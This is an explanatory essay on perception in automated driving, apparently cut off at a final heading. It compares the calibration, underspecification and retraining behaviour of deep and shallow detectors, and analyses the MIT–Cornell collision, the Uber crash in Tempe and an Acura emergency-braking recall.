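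The usual training loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A network that classifies every training image correctly can therefore keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident. That confidence carries over to new images, some of which it gets wrong. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while the quality of the probabilities declined, so developers who select networks by accuracy would have kept the overconfident version.

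This mechanism requires enough adjustable numbers to fit the training data, but it doesn't require many layers. Logistic regression applies an S-shaped curve to a linear score and minimises the same loss. If a flat boundary separates its training examples, multiplying all the weights by ten lowers the loss. With 3,780 gradient-histogram features and a few thousand windows, such a boundary will often exist. The problems in the 2005 comparison had at most 200 features for 4,000 cases, which may be why logistic regression did well there. Depth makes a perfect fit to the training data much more common, so the concern is larger for deep networks than for linear models.

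Temperature scaling divides all of a network's class scores by one number T before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the scores for pedestrian, cyclist and background are 4, 1 and 0. Without scaling, the probability of a pedestrian is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.94. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.74. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 to 1.26 percent, below LeNet's corrected error. However, Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to fit T came from the same source as the test images, an assumption that may not hold on the road.

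### Newer architectures

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement on 180 models from 16 families. Several newer families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, and better calibrated than AlexNet, which has only eight layers. Two of the best, including the Vision Transformer, did not use convolution, the sliding filters of earlier image networks. A larger version of the Vision Transformer misclassified fewer ImageNet images than a smaller one (11.8 percent against 19.4 percent) but had a higher calibration error (1.7 percent against 1.0 percent).

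These figures are not directly comparable with the 5.48 percent for ResNet in 2017, because Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images instead of 15 bins of equal width. Within one family, more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. But the 2021 study used the same measure for all families, and the newer ones were better calibrated than the older ones, both before and after temperature scaling.

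The amount of training data does not explain the improvement. For one ResNet design, pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images gave calibration errors of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 percent after temperature scaling. Model size does not explain it either. In most model families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images, as in 2017, but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, though they did not isolate which part of it.

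Most of the models were still slightly overconfident on ordinary images, and became more overconfident as images differed more from the training data. The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was underconfident on clean images, which offset the overconfidence that corruption causes and made its calibration seem to improve on corrupted images. A manufacturer that tested such a model only in moderate rain could wrongly conclude that it was well calibrated.

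### What a detector's score leaves out

The 2017 and 2021 measurements concern classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image or text. A road detector also has to find the objects, and it gives no score to those it misses. Suppose 100 pedestrians are in view and the detector reports 60, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 54 of the reports are correct. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, yet it has missed 46 people. A shallow detector has the same problem, since Platt scaling cannot correct the score of a window that an earlier step discarded.

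Many detection algorithms compute their scores with softmax, the formula in the temperature example, which divides a total of 1 among a fixed list of classes. If the list contains only pedestrians, vehicles and background, the scores for a deer on the road must still add up to 1 across those three. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that the scores cannot be read as probabilities of being right in an open world, where objects outside the list can appear. This limitation applies to any classifier with a fixed list of classes, however many layers it has.

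Researchers were still working on calibration in 2026. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) is about training networks for accuracy and calibration together, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) is about the mathematical properties of temperature scaling.

### Confidence far from the training data

The second reason that Willers and colleagues give comes from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. The argument then runs as follows:

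1. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one and never leaves it.
2. In that region, the score of each class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed.
3. The differences between the class scores therefore grow in proportion to α.
4. Softmax turns an ever larger lead into a probability that approaches 1.

This holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two classes have the same vₖ in a region. Temperature scaling cannot prevent it, because if we ignore the constant terms, dividing the scores by T only means that α has to be T times as large to reach the same confidence.

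Logistic regression does the same with a single region. Its probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))). If w·x = 0.5 and b = 0, the probability is 0.62. Multiplying the input by 10 raises it to 0.993, and multiplying by 20 raises it to 0.99995, although the input now resembles nothing in the training data. A linear support vector machine with Platt scaling behaves the same way. The effect comes from passing a linear score through an S-shaped curve, so it is not specific to deep networks.

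The gradient-histogram detector avoids the extreme case because its hand-designed features include a contrast correction that keeps the values in each block within fixed limits. Brightening an image therefore cannot raise the score indefinitely. However, Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to camera images, because these are also bounded. In a test, they scaled up random noise until networks were 99.9 percent confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the images still received a confidence above 95 percent.

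They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The table shows the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Random guessing among the ten classes would give a confidence of 0.1.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
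| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

The remedy worked on noise and helped with house numbers, but it did not help with unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs. An unknown vehicle on a normal street is more like those objects than like noise.

A kernel method, by contrast, can give low confidence far from its training data. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a weighted sum, with one term αₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²) for each training example xₗ. Far from all examples, every term approaches zero, so the class scores become nearly equal and the confidence approaches 1/K for K classes. Hein and colleagues prove a distance beyond which the confidence stays within a chosen margin of 1/K. For two classes, with γ = 1 and a total weight difference of 10, the confidence lies between 0.49 and 0.51 at any distance above 2.5 from the nearest example.

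A support vector machine with the same kernel falls back to its offset b, which may be a less neutral constant. If b = −1 and Platt scaling uses A = −2 and B = 0, the detector gives every sufficiently unfamiliar input a probability of 0.12 of being a pedestrian. It would then classify a person in an unusual costume as background with 0.88 confidence.

### Thresholds and tracking filters

A hand-written threshold gives no confidence score. The lidar rule accepts clusters 0.6 and 0.99 metres wide without distinguishing between them. Engineers can measure what share of accepted clusters are pedestrians and attach it to every detection as a confidence score, but that score will be wrong wherever conditions differ from those in which it was measured.

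Rule-based systems estimate uncertainty when they track objects over time. The standard method, a Kalman filter, predicts an object's position, corrects the prediction with each new measurement, and computes a covariance, which describes how far off its estimate is likely to be. For a single distance, if P is the variance of the prediction and R is the assumed variance of the sensor noise, the filter moves the estimate a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the way to the measurement. The new variance is (1 − K)P. The measured distance does not appear in the variance formula, so the calculated uncertainty depends entirely on the filter's assumptions.

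With P = 1 and R = 0.25 square metres, K is 0.8 and the new variance is 0.2, which means a typical error of 0.45 metres. If fog raises the real noise variance to 4 but R stays at 0.25, the actual variance is (1 − K)²P + K² × 4 = 2.6, which means a typical error of 1.6 metres. The filter still reports 0.45 metres, so a method with no training data can be overconfident by a factor of more than three.

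Engineers can detect this error while the car is driving, without labels. The squared difference between prediction and measurement should average P + R, or 1.25 in this example. In the fog it averages 5, which shows that the noise model is wrong. The check is possible because the sensor measures the quantity the filter predicted a moment earlier, whereas a camera image does not come with the correct label for the person in it.

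## Networks that score the same and fail differently

Developers usually compare detectors by accuracy on a test set, and sometimes by calibration. Both measures are averages, so two networks can match on them and still fail on different images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that this can happen even when developers train both networks the same way.

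The researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same images and settings. They changed only the random seed, the number the software uses to generate the starting weights and the order of the training images. On the ordinary test set, the 50 networks averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the test images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large.

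If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 networks typically lie half a point apart on the ordinary images and 11 points apart on the pixelated ones. Lucky guesses on individual images cannot explain the 11-point gap, because with 50,000 test images they would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points in the scores.

The researchers also fine-tuned one large pretrained network, BiT, 30 times from the same starting weights. These versions, too, differed more on some of the altered images than on the ordinary test, so pretraining did not remove the problem.

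D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many distinct models that test equally well. They distinguish this from a mismatch between the training data and the world. If no training image shows a wheelchair, for example, every network may miss wheelchair users. With underspecification, some of the networks would work in the new condition, but the usual test cannot show which ones.

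### Why a support vector machine gives one answer

A linear support vector machine is a good test of whether this problem is new, because training it twice on the same windows gives the same detector. Its training minimises ½‖w‖² plus a penalty for errors. Suppose two different lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, both reached the lowest possible total. The error penalty is convex, so at the average of the two lists it is no higher than the average of the two penalties. The other term becomes smaller:

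½‖(w₁ + w₂)/2‖² = ½ · (½‖w₁‖² + ½‖w₂‖²) − ⅛‖w₁ − w₂‖².

The average would therefore beat both lists, which contradicts the assumption that they were the best. Only one list of weights can be best. (The constant b can occasionally take a range of values, but the same software will normally settle on the same one.)

This argument fails for a network with even one hidden layer. For example, the network f(x) = max(0, u·x) + max(0, v·x) can be trained to output the absolute value of x. The weights u = 1 and v = −1 do this perfectly, and so do u = −1 and v = 1. Averaging the two solutions gives u = v = 0, and the network then always outputs zero. These two solutions compute the same function, but in larger networks, separate solutions can also compute different functions, and the random initial weights influence which one training reaches.

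Researchers account for this difference when they plan experiments. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), which compares methods for detecting leukaemia in images, reports results from three seeds for each deep network but from a single run for a support vector machine on fixed features.

### A repeatable choice can still be arbitrary

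Training can produce the same weights every time even when the data do not determine them. Suppose a detector uses only two features, the edges of a person's legs and the edge of the person's shadow. All the recordings come from sunny days, so both features are 1 for every pedestrian and 0 for every background window. With b = −1, the following weights all work equally well on these recordings.

| Weight for legs | Weight for shadow | ½‖w‖² | Score for a pedestrian in sunlight | Score without a shadow |
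|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Training a support vector machine favors small weights, so it produces the weights in the top row, which have the lowest ½‖w‖². At night, its score for a pedestrian drops to the threshold. Weights that relied on the legs alone would have been safer, but no test in sunlight could have revealed this.

Even a linear classifier can depend on the random seed. If developers leave out the term ½‖w‖² and adjust the weights step by step from a random start, each step changes both weights equally, because the two features are identical in the data. The initial difference between the weights therefore remains after training. This kind of chance result is not specific to deep networks, but adding one term to the formula prevents it in the linear classifier and not in deep networks.

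### Older methods with many good answers

Statisticians knew of this problem well before deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named it the Rashomon effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. His simplest example is choosing five of 30 possible variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and often many of the resulting equations have errors within 1 percent of the lowest. These equations lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Statisticians therefore cannot determine which model generated the data, as Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

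Once the five variables are fixed, the regression normally has a single best solution. Multiple solutions arise from choosing different variables. Designers of gradient histograms faced a similar choice among cell sizes, numbers of bins and methods of contrast correction.

Breiman found the effect in other methods too. Removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce quite a different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, each time from different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

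D'Amour and colleagues use the standard model of an epidemic as an example. It has only two adjustable numbers, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the length D of the infectious period in days. Early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early data cannot distinguish β = 0.25 and D = 10 from β = 0.35 and D = 5. Both give 0.15, but 23 percent of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and 11 percent in the second.

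The lidar rule tuned on weekday-morning recordings has the same weakness. Nobody in those recordings is shorter than 1.1 metres, and if all the litter bins are below 0.7 metres, any minimum height between those values gives a perfect result. But the choice decides whether the car detects a toddler who is 0.85 metres tall. The engineers can at least see the whole range of equally good limits and ask what might fall inside it.

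Several shallow detectors also had training problems with more than one solution. Deformable part models, which were among the leading object detectors around 2010, looked for parts such as a head and legs that could shift within the window. The annotators had marked only whole people, so the positions of the parts were hidden variables. Training alternated between two tasks:

1. Estimate where the parts are in each training window, using the current weights.
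2. Keep those positions fixed and train a support vector machine.

The second task has a single best solution, but the whole procedure does not, because different initial guesses about the parts can lead to different detectors. Fitting the mixture of bell curves for a Fisher vector can also produce different solutions. Even Dalal and Triggs's detector would have had somewhat different weights if they had drawn a different random set of 12,180 training windows from photographs without people.

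Rule-based software can behave randomly without any training. A common way to find the road surface in a lidar point cloud is to pick three points at random, fit a plane through them and count how many other points lie close to it. The software repeats this and keeps the plane with the most points close to it. If 60 percent of the points belong to the road, one attempt picks three road points with a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216. The chance that every attempt fails to do so is 0.8 percent after 20 attempts and about 0.006 percent after 40. More attempts therefore reduce the chance of a bad result by a predictable amount. Training two networks for longer, by contrast, does not guarantee that they will come to agree.

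The closest evidence from driving concerns a step after detection. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's action from the distances, positions and movements of objects around it, using 2,131 scenes recorded on real roads. All 100 boosted tree models performed within 2 percent of one another, and 32 of 116 graph neural networks came within 5 percent of the best. In both groups, the features that mattered for a prediction differed from model to model. Spieker and colleagues suggest that these differences come from the problem itself as well as from the models. The differences also appeared in boosted trees, a form of shallow learning, so they are not specific to deep networks. However, the models took symbolic descriptions of scenes as input, and the result may not carry over to models that take pixels.

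### Recent detectors and small test spreads

Studies of current detectors often report little variation between training runs. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors for everyday objects three times each, and the standard deviation of their average precision was 0.06 to 0.15 points. *NIF* (2026) found at most 0.105 points over four runs with two detectors for aerial images.

Both studies used ordinary test sets, on which D'Amour and colleagues had also found close agreement. The figures show that the reported gains in accuracy are unlikely to be luck, but not how the runs would differ in fog or on a pixelated image. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) states a similar limit for its own four runs, whose intervals describe variation among those runs, not uncertainty about new photographs.

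When developers adapt a pretrained model with only a few examples, scores can vary widely between training runs, even on the ordinary test. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested this on a model pretrained on images and text. Across eight datasets, the standard deviation between three random seeds averaged 28 percent of the mean score. For a detector of lacrosse players and equipment, the three scores were 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. Anyone who repeats the training will notice this variation.

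In end-to-end driving, a new seed can also disrupt the software that uses the network's output. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, studied systems in which perception passes a long list of learned numbers to a driving policy, instead of a list of boxes and speeds. Two perception networks can contain similar information but arrange it differently, so a policy trained with one may misread the other. They add a small layer that converts the new numbers z₂ into the old format, in the simplest case by z₂Aᵀ + b, with A and b fitted to pairs of outputs for the same scenes. In the hardest test, which changed the training domain, a convolutional version of the layer kept over 91 percent of the original driving score. Adaptation took 0.91 hours instead of 22.18. A support vector machine that reports boxes avoids this fault because engineers defined the interface, and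 a deep detector can be built to report boxes too.

### What a few thousand weights make easier

One explanation for these difficulties is that deep learning, through its scale, enlarged a problem that every trained detector already had. The gradient-histogram template has 3,780 weights, while even a fairly small modern image classifier may have 12 million, over 3,000 times as many.

Size alone does not explain why training runs differ. Breiman's small network had many solutions, while the Fisher vector classifier has about 330,000 weights but a single best solution once its features are fixed. Size does affect how tightly the data constrain the weights, though. Dalal and Triggs started with about three background windows for every weight, whereas a classifier with 12 million weights, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, has about nine weights for every image. Counting weights is only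 a rough guide, but a model that the data do not fully constrain can usually fit them in many ways.

For testing, the form of the calculation matters as much as its size. The template adds up its features, so a change that lowers certain histogram values by fixed amounts shifts the score by the same amount in every window, and an engineer can calculate that shift once. In a deep network, the effect of the same change can depend on the rest of the image, so developers have to test combinations. Results from one training run also do not establish how a network retrained with the same data and settings will behave under stress.

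Tracing an error back to the training data is easier with a support vector machine, because its score can also be written as

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x) + b,

where xᵢ is a training window, yᵢ is its label and αᵢ, between 0 and C, measures its influence. For a false alarm, the engineer can list the training windows that contributed most. This does not explain why the histograms of sea water and a car look alike, but it does connect the error to particular examples.

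With a network, the engineer might instead remove some suspected images, retrain and see whether the error disappears. But if it does, the cause may be the new seed or a small change in training. Suppose the share of wheelchair users the network misses varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and removing the images lowers it by 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n runs is 3 · √(2/n). For the 2-point effect to be twice the standard error, the engineer needs 18 runs with the images and 18 without. Each run of a large network may take days, so the network's size makes an existing difficulty much more time-consuming to resolve.

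The side effects of correcting an error are easier to limit in a lidar rule or a support vector machine than in a deep network. If an engineer lowers the minimum height in a lidar rule from 1 metre to 0.8, only clusters between those heights can get a different result. Retraining a support vector machine can change all its weights, but if b stays fixed, adding one window x moves the score of any other window x′ by at most C · ‖x‖ · ‖x′‖. The contrast correction scales each of the 105 blocks to a length of about 1, so ‖x‖ · ‖x′‖ is about 105. With C = 0.01, the value Dalal and Triggs used, the limit is about 1, so a pedestrian who already scored 1.5 stays above a threshold of 0. Adding thousands of windows removes this protection, but ordinary network training has no comparably useful limit even for one image.

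### Errors introduced by retraining

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how often a new network fails where the old one succeeded. They call such a case a negative flip and define the negative flip rate as

NFR = (number of images that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (number of all images).

Two ResNet-152 networks with different starting weights both had an accuracy of 78.3 percent on ImageNet but differed on 10.4 percent of the images. If replacing one with the other fixes as many errors as it adds, it adds errors on 5.2 percent of the images without changing the overall accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet with the much more accurate ResNet-152 added errors on about 3 percent of the images.

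Yan and colleagues then tried to reduce these errors. Giving extra weight to training images that the old network had recognised helped only slightly. Focal distillation worked better. It penalises the new network when its output differs from the old one's, and does so more heavily on images that the old network got right. They also compared ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks. The table shows results for a smaller network on ImageNet.

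| Training method | Error of old model | Error of new model | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 30.24% | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles | 26.07% | 25.98% | 1.70% |

In the ordinary case, the new network got 30.29 percent of the images wrong. Both networks failed on 23.85 percent, so about 79 percent of the new network's errors were shared. Random differences between runs matter, but most errors had a more stable cause, such as the data, the design or the difficulty of the images. A second network trained in the same way would therefore be a poor backup for the first.

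The ensembles had the fewest negative flips but about sixteen times as many weights, which is a heavy load for a car's computer. Breiman had reported a similar benefit from combining logistic regressions, which made them more accurate and more stable.

Retraining a support vector machine on identical data would cause no negative flips. In practice, manufacturers retrain because they have new data, and Yan and colleagues did not compare the two methods in that situation. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained classifier on old and new data together still gives a high rate of negative flips. *ELODI* (2022) reports that negative flips typically include mistakes made with high confidence, which a cautious threshold would not catch. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024)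 reports that an update can also make a model vulnerable to altered versions of images on which the old model was robust.

Having many equally good models can also help developers. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduces a way to approximate the set of nearly optimal prototypical-part networks, which compare parts of an image with learned examples. Developers can then search the set for a network that meets an extra requirement, such as not relying on a shadow. They still need to know that the shadow is a problem, and they need images without one to check the replacement.

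## Crashes and false braking in vehicles with hand-written perception rules

Most of the evidence so far comes from test images. Accidents are cruder evidence, but they involve complete vehicles, and in a few cases investigators have traced an error to a particular rule.

### Two robots at a junction

In November 2007 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a race for driverless cars on a closed course at a former air base in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless cars shared the course with human-driven cars for six hours. About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's car, Skynet, collided at low speed. Both were only scraped and finished the race. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs the accident from the logs of both cars. Members of both teams wrote the paper, so they were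 investigating their own software.

Talos detected obstacles mainly with lidar. Fifteen times a second, its software grouped the laser points above the ground into clusters, matched each cluster with one from the previous round and calculated its speed from the change in position. It then classified each cluster as a static or moving obstacle, with no category for vehicles.

Measured speeds can be misleading when the sensor is moving. As a car drives past a wall, more of the wall comes into view, so the visible part shifts although the wall stands still. A patch of wall seen through a narrow gap between nearby objects can look like an approaching car. This is a lidar version of the aperture problem in optical flow. The MIT team suppressed such false movement by counting an obstacle as moving only if its speed exceeded 3.0 metres per second.

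Skynet was driving at about 1.5 metres per second, so Talos classified it as a group of static obstacles. Talos's planner would have closed off an area ahead of a moving obstacle, in proportion to its speed, but it did not do this for Skynet and planned a path close around its front. At that speed, Skynet could advance 3 metres in two seconds, which was enough to close the gap. About 0.55 seconds before the impact, Talos's planner found no safe path left. According to Fletcher and colleagues, Talos would have yielded if Skynet had been driving faster than the threshold for classifying an obstacle as moving.

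A second rule contributed. Talos normally kept a buffer zone in front of and behind a static obstacle on the road, in case it was a waiting car. The software left out this zone inside junctions because the engineers assumed that static obstacles there would be signposts, traffic islands or overhanging trees.

The speed threshold had already caused a collision about an hour and a half earlier. Another robot, Caroline, drove slowly towards Talos in an open area. Talos classified Caroline as a static obstacle and kept adjusting its path around it until the two touched.

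### Why the MIT team had no category for vehicles

The MIT team had tried to recognise vehicles and given up. Their first rule classified anything about the size of a car as a car, which produced many false alarms in cluttered streets. Until June 2007 they used size together with closeness to a lane. During one test, sensor noise made the software briefly lose track of a waiting car. When the car reappeared, the software gave it a new ID and treated it as a new arrival at the junction, so Talos went out of turn.

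The team concluded that any classifier would sometimes be wrong and that developers of later steps tended to trust its output too much. The team divided obstacles into moving and static ones to make fewer assumptions. This worked for most of the race, but it left out cars that were stopped or creeping and might drive off at any moment.

A lower threshold would have classified Skynet as moving, but it would also have misclassified more walls as moving cars. The MIT engineers could at least state exactly which moving objects the threshold would miss. For instance, it would also have classified an adult walking at 1.4 metres per second as static.

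### A phantom obstacle in front of Skynet

Skynet was in Talos's way because of a perception error of its own. Its software combined laser, radar and camera measurements and had to decide which measurement came from which obstacle. If Z stands for all the measurements, N for their assignment to obstacles and X for the obstacles' positions and speeds, the software estimated

p(N, X | Z) = p(N | Z) · p(X | N, Z).

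The first factor covers the assignment. Skynet tried many random ones and favoured those that fitted the measurements. The second covers the tracking, which Skynet did with a form of Kalman filter for each obstacle. If the assignment is wrong, the filter can follow an object that does not exist.

This happened as Skynet turned into the junction. The software had drawn the edges of the lane as straight lines between GPS points, which cut off part of the sharp turn, and concrete barriers filled much of what was left. Skynet therefore had to drive close to the barriers, where its lasers and radars produced more false detections. One wrong assignment created a phantom obstacle in the lane, and Skynet braked hard. The software deleted the phantom after about two seconds, but by then the planner had marked the lane as blocked, and Skynet backed up by one car length. Skynet's procedure for blocked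 lanes started ten times during the race.

Skynet then stood in the junction, unable to find a path, until a small change in the laser data made the way ahead seem clear. It drove off just as Talos was passing on the left. Skynet's planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane Skynet had drawn. The lasers on that side scanned vertically and could not measure speed, so Skynet began tracking Talos as a moving obstacle only one second before the collision.

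One cause was an ordinary programming error that made the road 3 metres too wide on Talos's map. Without this error, Talos would have queued behind the car that was following Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues attribute the other causes to difficult trade-offs. In the terms of ISO 21448, these other causes are functional insufficiencies, and a slow car in a junction was the triggering condition.

According to their account, none of the steps that failed relied on a classifier trained on examples. They do not explain how the commercial vehicle-detection software that Skynet ran on a rear-facing camera worked, but they do not list it among the causes. The collision therefore shows that rule-based perception can miss a moving car and report an obstacle that isn't there.

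### Nearly six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The car, a modified Volvo, had lidar, radar and cameras. Its software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", which meant unknown.

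The software then predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, an object in a traffic lane that the software had classified as a vehicle would usually get the goal of following that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

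The table shows what this meant for the woman, who was walking across the road the whole time.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
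| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Until 1.5 seconds before the crash, the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. When it briefly kept her in the same class, it could use a few of her past positions to predict her movement, but it still assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the lane.

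The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the car began holding back emergency braking for one second. The engineers had programmed this delay to avoid braking for false alarms, giving the car time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Because it couldn't, the car sounded a warning and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator, who had been looking down, steered 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 63 kilometres per hour.

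### What the discarded positions cost

Judging by the lane widths, the woman walked about 9 metres between the first detection and the impact, or 1.6 metres per second. This rough calculation suggests that if the program had kept her past positions and extended them in a straight line, it would have predicted her in the car's lane, even if it had misclassified her.

The car also had room to stop for some of that time. Its software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. At 72 kilometres per hour, the car would need about 42 metres to stop, including almost 26 while the braking built up. The car was about 50 metres from her when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, but only about 22 metres away when the software detected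 the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact.

This assumes the software could have measured her speed reliably from the first few positions, which is uncertain because the lidar's measurements did not at first continue the radar's track. But she was in view long enough that even a late correct prediction would have helped.

The MIT team had encountered a milder form of this problem in 2007, when a waiting car lost its place in the queue along with its identification number. They responded by not using vehicle classes. The Uber software assigned a class to each object, and its path prediction depended on that class staying the same.

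### Which part of the Uber software was learned

The NTSB does not identify the type of classifier in the parts of its account that cover the detection. Ranney, an Uber engineer who worked on simulation, described the software of the same type of test car in a talk, *Inside a Self-driving Uber*. He called perception "mostly learned models", trained on sensor data in which people had drawn boxes around objects, and said path prediction combined hand-coded algorithms and learned models. His description makes it likely that a learned model produced the changing classes, but he does not mention deep networks in this context.

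The contributions can be separated roughly as follows.

| Step | Probable origin | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Mostly learned | The class kept changing and was never "pedestrian" |
| Keeping track of positions | Design rule | The software discarded the history at each change |
| Assigning a goal | Design rule | Goals followed the lane, and unknown objects had none |
| Emergency braking | Design rule | The car held back braking for a second, then did not brake hard |

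The first row is less certain than it looks because the software combined three sensors using a priority scheme, and switching between them may explain some of the changes.

It is also unclear how the software treated pedestrians away from crossings. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a more technical document from the same investigation, states that the software assigned them no explicit goal but could predict their path from their speed if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. The software could therefore, in principle, recognise a pedestrian in the middle of the block. Yet one passage of the NTSB's main report attributes the missing pedestrian classification to the lack of a crosswalk at that spot, which would mean that a rule had affected the classification. Elsewhere, the main report states that the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to cross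 there, and it calls identifying objects a challenging task. This second explanation puts more of the blame on the classifier.

The missing goal was an avoidable gap in the specification. Uber's training prepared operators for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and to brake hard even when this can only soften a collision. When the company simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation does not show which improvement would have been enough on its own, because both the classification and the rules had changed.

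The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, which used radar and a camera. Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. A separate system with a simpler task might have saved her, though the NTSB does not say whether Volvo's system recognised pedestrians by rules or by a learned model.

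### Emergency braking beside a guardrail

Uber's engineers delayed braking because they feared false alarms, and such alarms have caused accidents in production cars. In 2015 Honda recalled just under 48,000 Acura MDX and RLX cars worldwide, from model years 2014 and 2015, because of a fault in their radar-based emergency braking system. According to Claims Journal's *Acura Recalls MDX, RLX for Glitch in Automatic Braking System* (2015), the system could brake for no reason if the car was driving along an iron fence or metal guardrail while another vehicle accelerated in front of it. The problem first appeared in Japan in November 2013, when an SUV braked suddenly and caused a rear-end collision.

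NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, counted 19,502 affected vehicles in the United States and wrote that the system might interpret metal fences or guardrails as obstacles. Acura (2015) described the fault slightly differently, as a wrong prediction of a collision when a vehicle ahead was travelling near a metal structure. This may mean that the structure caused the radar software to misjudge the vehicle.

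Assigning radar echoes to the wrong object, an error similar to Skynet's, could explain both descriptions, although none of the documents confirms this. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second and the vehicle 30 metres ahead drives at 23, so the gap is growing and there is no danger. If the software attaches an echo from the guardrail to the track of that vehicle, it calculates that the vehicle has stopped. The gap then seems to be closing at 20 metres per second, which would leave 30/20 = 1.5 seconds before a crash, so the car brakes.

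The recall documents also don't specify whether engineers wrote the faulty decision rule or a program learned it from data. Honda Canada's *Statement by Acura Regarding CMBS Radar Error Recall* attributes the error to the system's "logic", but a company could use that word for either kind of rule, and a software update, Honda's remedy, could fix either. A deep network is unlikely because the fault appeared in a production car in 2013, only a year after such networks had their breakthrough in image recognition. A hand-written rule or a small trained classifier is more likely.

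### Why crash counts do not compare methods

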